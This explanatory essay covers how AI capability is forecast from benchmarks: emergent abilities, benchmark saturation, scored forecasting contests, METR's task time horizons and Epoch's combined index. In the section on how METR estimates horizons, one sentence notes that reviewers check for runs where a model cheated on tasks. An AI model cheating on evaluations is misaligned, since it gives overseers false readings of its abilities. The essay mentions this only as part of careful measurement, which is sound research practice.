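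### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The hardest case for extrapolation is a task on which every model scores near zero until one suddenly does well. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. If such abilities are common, a flat line of low scores is no evidence that an ability is far away.

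In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the scoring rule creates many of the jumps. Suppose a task requires a five-digit answer and gives a point only if every digit is right. A model that independently gets each digit right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, the score goes from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model with a true accuracy of half a percent will more often than not score zero on 100 questions.

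They checked this on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they still marked whole answers right or wrong but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

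Ruan and colleagues attribute some apparent jumps in benchmark scores to having too few models. With five models spread over a huge range of compute, a steep but smooth curve looks like a step. When they used dozens of models, four supposedly emergent tasks followed logistic curves, and the models scoring only slightly above chance were often enough to predict where the rise would come.

These objections don't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models through training and found that performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam rose sharply only once training loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring used the probability of the right answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds jumps on tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script, whatever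 the metric. Chance can also affect the results. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, and tested them on longer sums. The results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure. For a task like this, a forecaster can at best give the probability that a particular model will succeed.

The scoring-rule argument is convincing for most of the reported cases, but it is of limited help to forecasters. Leaderboards usually publish only the all-or-nothing score, so outsiders cannot see the smooth progress on individual steps. That score is also often the one that matters in practice, since a program with one wrong line may not run. When step-level results are available, forecasters can do better by extrapolating accuracy on the individual steps and then working out what it implies for the whole task.

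### How long one benchmark stays useful

Scores near zero or the ceiling give only a rough estimate of the curve's position. With a ceiling of 100 percent, the standard error of a logit is about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), where n is the number of questions and p is the score as a fraction. For 400 questions, this is 0.10 at a score of 50 percent and 0.36 at 2 or 98 percent. At the pace of the invented example, an error of 0.10 equals about six weeks of progress, and an error of 0.36 equals more than five months. Uncertainty about faulty questions makes estimates near the ceiling even less precise.

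This leaves a window in the middle, and AI can cross it quickly, as it did on MMLU between 2020 and 2023. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor released in early 2025, the best score rose from 13.4 to 44.7 percent by April 2026, according to Lee. A forecaster needs several results inside the window before a fit means much, and by then AI has already crossed part of it. The curve can give a date for reaching 90 percent on that exam, but it provides no information about abilities that the exam's hardest questions do not require.

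To look further ahead, forecasters have to link the old test to a harder one. Costa compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro using the six models in the sample that had taken both. In raw percentages, a one-point gain on MMLU corresponded to a gain of about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. In logits the ratio was nearly one to one, at 0.98, which supports using logits to link the tests. But the 95 percent interval ran from 0.79 to 1.16, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10 percent mismatch would take about 23 models with scores on both tests. Indices that combine many benchmarks also rely on models that have taken more than one test.

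## Have benchmarks been saturated sooner than forecasters predicted?

Several groups have collected advance forecasts of benchmark performance since 2021, and AI has exceeded most of them, though not all. A forecast published in advance is a harder test than a curve fitted to old data, because the forecaster cannot adjust it to fit the result.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MMLU, and another was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems from Steinhardt's research group. The other two were vision benchmarks, one for labelling actions in short videos and one for recognising small pictures altered to fool the program. The forecasters came through Hypermind, which pays people for accurate probabilities, and each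 question carried a $5,000 prize pool.

When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9 percent. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters' central prediction for June 2022 was 12.7 percent and the actual score was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, they predicted 57.1 percent and the actual score was about 68 percent. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on video and somewhat slower on altered pictures.

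Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which explains part of the surprise. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put a 40 percent chance on his 90 percent interval including the MMLU result if there had been no limit. For MATH, he thought the result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score, with no limit on the distribution. The score reached in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

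The forecast error on MATH was so large partly because of a coincidence in timing, though. A single model, Google's Minerva, raised the best score from 7 to 50 percent, and its result was published on the day the 2022 forecasts fell due. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. Fitting a curve to the earlier results couldn't have predicted the jump, because there were hardly any and all of them were very low.

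A trend line would have improved the MMLU forecast. According to Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent and GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent. OpenAI announced these models in February 2019 and May 2020. A straight line through the two points reaches about 63 percent in June 2022, roughly halfway between the forecast and the result.

Forecasters did better in the second year, with one exception. Steinhardt registered personal forecasts in July 2022, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. But Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. At one point in 2022, their median forecast for the following June was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2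 percent. GPT-4 then scored 86.4 percent.

### Tournaments and surveys since 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were specialists in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities the participants assigned to what later happened.

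| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, so general pessimism about technology can't explain their low AI forecasts.

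Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. The group's median was much more accurate than a typical individual, but it also showed no advantage over the formula. Many of these questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such a formula, so the result is only weak evidence about AI benchmarks.

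Forecasters did better in the survey for 2025 run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of the survey's 421 respondents with the results. Pimpale and colleagues had also published trend extrapolations to January 2026 for three of the benchmarks, which allows a direct comparison between the respondents' forecasts and fitted curves.

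| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Survey median | Fitted trend | Result at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

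Respondents' forecasts and the extrapolated curves had similar errors on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but respondents were far more accurate on RE-Bench. They also judged their own uncertainty well. The share of their 80 percent intervals that contained the result ranged from 70 percent on Cybench to 87 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

Some of the agreement on FrontierMath is luck. OpenAI's o3 model jumped to about 24 percent on the benchmark while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the jump and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the first and last scores are not strictly comparable.

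Half of these respondents expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030, which made them unrepresentative of the public and even of AI researchers. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that their accuracy in predicting benchmarks would "naively" put the world on track for that date. But people who agree about next year's scores can disagree by decades about what will follow, and the survey results don't support the inference. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was well within chance.

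The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI every month, has again been too cautious. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest benchmark, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent just after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the model had solved five of 15 problems. With so few problems, the standard error is about 12 points, so the result shows that the forecast was too low but not by how much.

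### Forecasts for 2026

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. Cotra withdrew the forecast seven weeks later because METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Even at the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would reach about 32 hours by December.

The same pace leads to only 14 hours if it starts from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the model's confidence interval. But Cotra also had more direct evidence. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's test set that would take a person more than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if the time horizon could still be measured by then.

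In August, Cotra's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten further predictions from January, each about a concrete task such as planning a wedding or beating a video game. AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted. It was far ahead of schedule in mathematics, where several systems got perfect marks at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, and roughly on schedule in video and logistics. Cotra adds that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

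AI came close to the year-end forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel within weeks. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five) that AI would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from a measured 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel's medians nearly matched a simple extrapolation of the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months and would grow from 1.5 hours in April to about 3.4 hours at the end of December.

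Bettors did no better on FrontierMath's Tier 4, a harder set of research-level problems that Epoch AI added in July 2025. Early in 2026, traders on a small Manifold prediction market, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, gave a 4 percent chance that the best score would reach 90 percent by the end of the year, but it reached that level by September.

### Are benchmarks saturating faster?

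The best score on Tier 4 was about 5 percent at launch. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). By comparison, the best MMLU score took about four years to rise from GPT-3's 44 percent to the high eighties.

Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), the paper that introduced it, reported a best score of 8 percent. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That score still left room for improvement, even though the model could use tools, which make the exam easier.

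Two famous tests can't establish a general trend. Contextual AI's *Plotting progress in AI* finds that recent benchmarks were solved sooner after their introduction than those of earlier decades. It also finds that scores rose slightly more slowly for a while, when researchers wrote harder tests and stopped training models specially for each one. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) collected developers' reported scores on 52 benchmarks. At least one family of models had passed 80 percent on 27 of them, and nearly all of the other 25 were recent. However, models have had longer to reach that score on older tests, so this pattern would appear even if the pace of saturation had never changed.

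*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that among the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied, 54.5 percent of those more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9 percent of those less than two years old. If every benchmark had the same chance of becoming saturated in any month, the rate for the older group would imply that no more than about 27 percent of the newer group should be saturated. The newer benchmarks therefore seem to have saturated faster.

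The evidence is thin, though. Those percentages could come from as few as three benchmarks out of seven and six out of eleven. Akhtar and colleagues also took many of their benchmarks from developers' reports and generally required a benchmark to appear in at least five of those reports, so a new one had to become popular quickly to be included. A better study would follow every benchmark from its release, including obscure and unsolved ones, and record when the best score passed a fixed level.

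A test can also become too easy for the best models long before it stops being useful for the rest. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a set of questions about Taiwan that its developers selected so that the models of August 2026 would score between 46.9 and 74.6 percent. By mid-October, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard scored above that range, and the best scored 91.6 percent. The questions still separated the models widely, with a median score of 45.4 percent. But only the best models matter for timelines, and for them the intended level of difficulty had lasted about six weeks.

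### Where progress was slower

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a forecast that was too high. The AI 2027 scenario predicted that the top score would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario, estimated that overall progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

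The survey respondents also predicted scores that were too high on the same benchmark. Some reasoned that companies were working hard to raise their scores on it and that progress is fastest in the middle of an S-curve. Faulty questions probably don't explain why scores fell short of the forecasts. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5 to 10 percent of the questions are flawed, and found that at least one model had solved 87 percent of the problems.

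Some forecasters lengthened their timelines after seeing AI progress in 2025. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains that its author had thought unusually fast progress was plausible that year but had not seen it. It concludes that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a trend-breaking breakthrough.

AI also still does badly on some tests. EBR-bench, which Epoch AI launched in July 2026, tests whether models improve with practice by having them play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that they do. This result shows a weakness at one date. The benchmark is too new to have a trend, and Tier 4 looked just as hard when it was two months old, so nobody can yet say whether progress on EBR-bench is slow.

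### Why the forecasts missed

The first year of Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey included 13 questions about AI test results. AI did better than forecast on nine, about as forecast on two and worse on two. People may mostly remember the benchmarks that were saturated quickly, and accounts of Steinhardt's contest usually mention MATH and seldom the altered pictures. But selective memory can't account for these results, because the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. The sample still has limits, since MATH and MMLU each appear twice and organisers may prefer tests on which they expect progress.

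Some forecasters discounted the trend or ignored it. In the 2025 survey, people who gave low figures for Cybench tended to argue that the tasks were hard instead of extrapolating from existing scores. Others expected companies to keep high scores on a hacking test to themselves. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits to a similar error, reading low scores on a linear scale. A rise from 2 to 4 percent looks trivial on that scale, but on a logistic curve it is nearly as large as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

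In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He reports that it had reached 94 percent by September 2026. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. He notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

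In other cases forecasters followed the trend and the trend sped up. This best fits the time-horizon forecasts of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel matched the long-run pace, and Cotra had forecast a faster one. Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a figure halfway between the old pace and the new one. More recently, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

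Simple extrapolation would have avoided only the errors forecasters made by neglecting the trend. On MMLU, a straight line through GPT-3's score and the June 2022 result reaches nearly 80 percent a year later, which would have halved Hypermind's second miss. On Humanity's Last Exam, a logistic curve through scores of 8 percent in early 2025 and 44.7 percent in April 2026 gives about 70 percent for November, close to the actual 74.2 percent.

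Trend extrapolation would not have predicted Minerva's jump on MATH, and for time horizons in 2026 it would have done no better than the panel and worse than Cotra. On FrontierMath, the forecast depends on where the curve starts. A logistic curve through the scores of 2 percent in November 2024 and 40.7 percent in December 2025 gives 89 percent for September 2026. A curve that starts a month later, from o3's 24 percent, gives 55 percent.

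## How does the task time horizon put tests of different difficulty on one trend line?

A percentage score is comparable only with other scores on the same benchmark. GPT-2 would score about zero on a test hard enough to distinguish between the models of 2026, and every recent model would get nearly full marks on a test easy enough for GPT-2. METR avoids this problem by rating each task according to how long it takes a skilled person, then estimating the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a "common currency" for very different tasks.

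### How METR estimates a horizon

The 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* came from three collections:

- SWAA has 66 single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. METR wrote them because the other tasks were too long for models from before 2023.
- HCAST has 97 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take between a minute and 30 hours. A one-minute task is to look up a fact on Wikipedia, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.
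- RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each.

METR then timed people doing the tasks. Its own staff did the short steps, and paid professionals with about five years' experience on average did the longer ones. The professionals worked in the same computer environment as the AI and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. The more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable human time, so its researchers estimated how long a person would take.

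A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. METR uses the geometric mean because a few people take much longer than the rest, and one very slow person would distort an ordinary average.

Each model attempts each task about eight times (six in METR's more recent tests), using software that lets it run commands and see the results. A program scores every attempt, and METR converts partial scores to pass or fail using a threshold based on human performance. On the research problems, for example, a model has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR's reviewers look for runs where the model cheated.

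The last step is to fit a curve to each model's passes and fails:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where

- p is the predicted probability that the model completes the task;
- t is the length of the task in human time;
- h is the model's 50% time horizon;
- β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer;
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability.

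The values of t come from the human timings, and the fit gives the h and β that best match the model's results. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Since σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is ln 4, or about 1.39, the 80% horizon is h × 2^(−1.39/β). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β on the original tasks at roughly 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 120 × 2^(−2.31), or about 24 minutes.

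| Length of task | Predicted success with h = 2 hours and β = 0.6 |
| --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

Real models are close to this example. METR's first estimates for GPT-5 were a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Across the models in the original study, the 80% horizon was between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon.

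Many jobs need much higher reliability than that. On the example curve, the 99% horizon is only about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. The shape of the curve also matters more at high success rates. METR and the philosopher Toby Ord suggest that long tasks may be harder because they have more steps that can go wrong. If a model had the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, not a fifth.

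### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long the model can work on its own, as people often assume. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. A model that ran all night without finishing anything difficult would still have a short horizon.

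GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So it does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task, and running it again would help with only some of the tasks it fails.

A task's length also has to come from a single connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

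The comparison uses the time a skilled newcomer would take. Contractors who were given a few real issues from METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Work that takes a newcomer two hours might therefore take an experienced colleague between 7 and 24 minutes. The models' results on these issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

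### The trend from 2019 to 2025

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. The original study lists a horizon of 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all the frontier models' horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled about as fast, every 204 days.

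The way METR joined the very short tasks to the longer ones, across a gap at around a minute, doesn't seem to have created the trend. When METR left out the short tasks and used only models from 2023 onwards, the models' horizons grew about 20 percent faster than the long-run rate.

METR extended the line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a central date of mid-2029. The horizon had grown faster across the seven frontier models from 2024 and early 2025, and a line through those alone gave a 50% chance of reaching one month by some time in 2027. METR had little confidence in the faster line because it was based on so few models.

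### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which had 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the new suite.

| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 |
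| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Nearly all of these changes were within the old confidence intervals, but estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161. For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. For the whole period since 2019, it stayed at about 196 days, though METR used its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

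So changing the tasks, without changing the models, shortened the recent doubling time by a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had no strict rule for choosing tasks, so it can't say which mix is right, though it considers the larger suite an improvement.

The new suite also relied more on estimates for its longest tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the other 26.

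### Running out of long tasks

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the expanded suite as already "nearly saturated". In May METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite.

If all 31 long tasks take eight hours and β is 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon should pass about 65 percent of them, and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 77 percent. With 31 tasks, the standard error is about 9 points, so a 12-point gap could easily be due to chance. The suite therefore cannot reliably tell the two models apart on its hardest tasks. The lengths of those tasks are also uncertain, which Cotra gives as a reason not to take METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

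The 80% horizon stays measurable for longer because the suite has more tasks of that length. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos was 3.1 hours, about a fifth of 16 hours, which is consistent with the example curve. After the 50% horizon has passed the longest tasks, a forecaster can still use the 80% horizon as a current starting point for about two more doublings, as long as the milestone is also set at 80% success.

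### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published results on a suite with much longer tasks. They estimated that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.9). Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

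The new suite also has more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgment, where models did worse than on coding. METR still measures tasks by how long human testers take, but the lengths of the new long tasks are estimates, as Newsroom America reports. Timing them all would be very expensive. Having three people complete one 40-hour task takes at least 120 hours, nearly 5 percent of all the human time in the original study, and often more than half of the attempts at long tasks fail.

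| Suite and period | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 166 to 240 days | 3.4 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 2.1 to 4.9 months | 10 times |

The estimates in the table cover different periods and tasks, so they don't establish that progress sped up with each update. The interval for the latest estimate, about 64 to 149 days, includes January's estimate of 131 days but not the original 207 days, so the recent pace is clearly faster than the long-run one.

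A working month is about four working weeks, or two doublings beyond the one-week level Faisal reports. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a month by about the middle of 2027. That is two years earlier than the central date in METR's original study and matches the faster trend line, in which METR had little confidence.

### Horizons on other kinds of task

All these figures come from software and research tasks. In July 2025 METR applied the method to nine benchmarks, most of them in other fields. It ran almost no new tests and instead combined published scores with rough human times from whatever sources it could find. For one set of programming problems, the times came from a METR researcher's interview practice. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, the same researcher timed themselves working on 28 problems and got 24 right. Where a benchmark published only an overall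 score, METR assumed a β of 0.6 and estimated the horizon that would produce that score.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | Not comparable | About 20 months |

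METR saw no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. It cautions that each benchmark's figures are noisy, and that its sample consists mainly of fields where AI is relatively good. Management and nursing, the most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks barely test.

The horizon method works only if length predicts difficulty, so it makes no sense for some tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82 percent of questions about videos of under two minutes and 67 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline puts its 50% horizon at over 1,000 minutes of video, mostly because a longer video doesn't make the question much harder. Length does predict difficulty overall on METR's own suite. The exception, found by Nguyen and Fithian, is an easy stretch of tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, which spans almost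 four doublings.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* covers 17 unusual machine-learning problems. Its author could not afford to pay people to do them, so four AI models estimated how long a typical researcher would need to reach each of five scores. By those estimates, the horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months. The author estimated times for three of the problems before seeing the models' answers, and these estimates were 3 to 8 times lower than the models'. Rescaling all the models' estimates to match the author's cut the horizons by about the same factor but lengthened the doubling time only to 5.7 months.

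This agreement with METR's pace is encouraging because the tasks are different, but nobody has timed a person on any of the 17 problems. The results also show a weakness in the method. GPT-5's horizon was shorter when the author counted only high scores as success. The method counts an hour a person spends finding a clever idea the same as an hour spent writing routine code, but the routine code is probably much easier for AI.

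*BRIDGE* (2026) criticises METR's comparison across fields for relying on benchmark-specific rules of thumb, which become less dependable as tasks get more varied and open-ended. It proposes estimating each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then converting difficulty into human time using tasks that people have already been timed on. This avoids timing people on every new benchmark, but the conversion still depends on the old timings and on the assumption that difficulty for AI tracks human time in the new field.

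The pace also depends on whether models can reason in writing. Gould and colleagues (2026) found that the horizon of models that had to answer without written reasoning doubled every 373 days. That is about twofold growth in a year, compared with almost sevenfold in Time Horizon 1.1. Much of the recent growth may therefore come from models learning to use written intermediate steps well, though differences in the tasks could explain part of the gap.

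### When the slopes agree and the levels don't

A measured horizon that is too high makes the forecast date too early, as does a milestone that is set too low. If the horizon for the relevant kind of work is k times shorter than the measured one and grows at the same rate, the forecast date moves later by log₂ k doubling times, no matter how distant the milestone is.

| True horizon shorter by a factor of | Delay if doubling takes 207 days | Delay at 131 days | Delay at 3.6 months |
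| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 23 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| 50 | 38 months | 24 months | 20 months |

This is why METR describes computer use, with a horizon about 50 times shorter, as only around two years behind. For the same reason, the difference between a contractor's and a maintainer's time shifts forecast dates less than its size suggests. Even a factor of 18 is just over four doublings, or about 15 months at the latest pace.

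A different slope causes far larger forecast errors. If two abilities both have a one-hour horizon today, each needs 7.4 doublings to reach 167 hours. That takes a little over two years at 3.6 months per doubling, but about twelve years at the 20 months METR found for driving. METR's study covered too few fields to show how many others are improving that slowly.

The slope within a suite deserves more trust than the level because if METR happens to pick tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon rises together and the slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested several ways of handling uncertain human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

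Errors in the human task times leave the slope of the trend unchanged only if they affect short and long tasks by the same proportion. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 10 to 160 minutes in 16 months, which is four doublings of four months each. If the tasks rated at 10 minutes really take people 20, the horizon doubled only three times, taking more than five months each time. Something similar happened when METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, where the human times are engineers' estimates. The horizon seemed to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. METR found that the estimates were too low for the easiest tasks, which would make weak models look weaker than they were and progress look faster.

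Other errors make progress look too slow. METR discards failed human attempts, which are more common on long tasks, so it probably underestimates how long those tasks take. ErnestScribbler says that if stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, their speed would also make those tasks look shorter, and has asked METR for the data needed to check. But since 2026 the top of the trend line has depended mostly on tasks whose lengths are estimates. If those estimates are more inflated for longer tasks, the horizon will appear to double too fast, and comparing models on the same suite won't reveal the error.

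## Can many benchmarks be combined into one measure of capability?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the scores that AI models already have on dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. It requires little new testing and, unlike METR's time horizon, doesn't depend on people timing every task or at least estimating how long it takes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method. Google DeepMind funded the work.

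### How the index works

The method gives each AI model one level of capability and each benchmark one level of difficulty, on the same scale:

s = σ(α(C − D))

where

- s is the predicted score, between 0 and 1;
- C is the model's capability;
- D is the benchmark's difficulty;
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability;
- σ is the logistic function, as in METR's formula.

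A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent, and a model two units above it scores 88 percent. A benchmark whose questions are about equally hard has a steep slope, because models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a small range of capability. Exam boards use almost the same formula, under the name item response theory, to compare students who sat different papers. They apply it to single questions, whereas Epoch applies it to each benchmark's average score, which is often the only result published.

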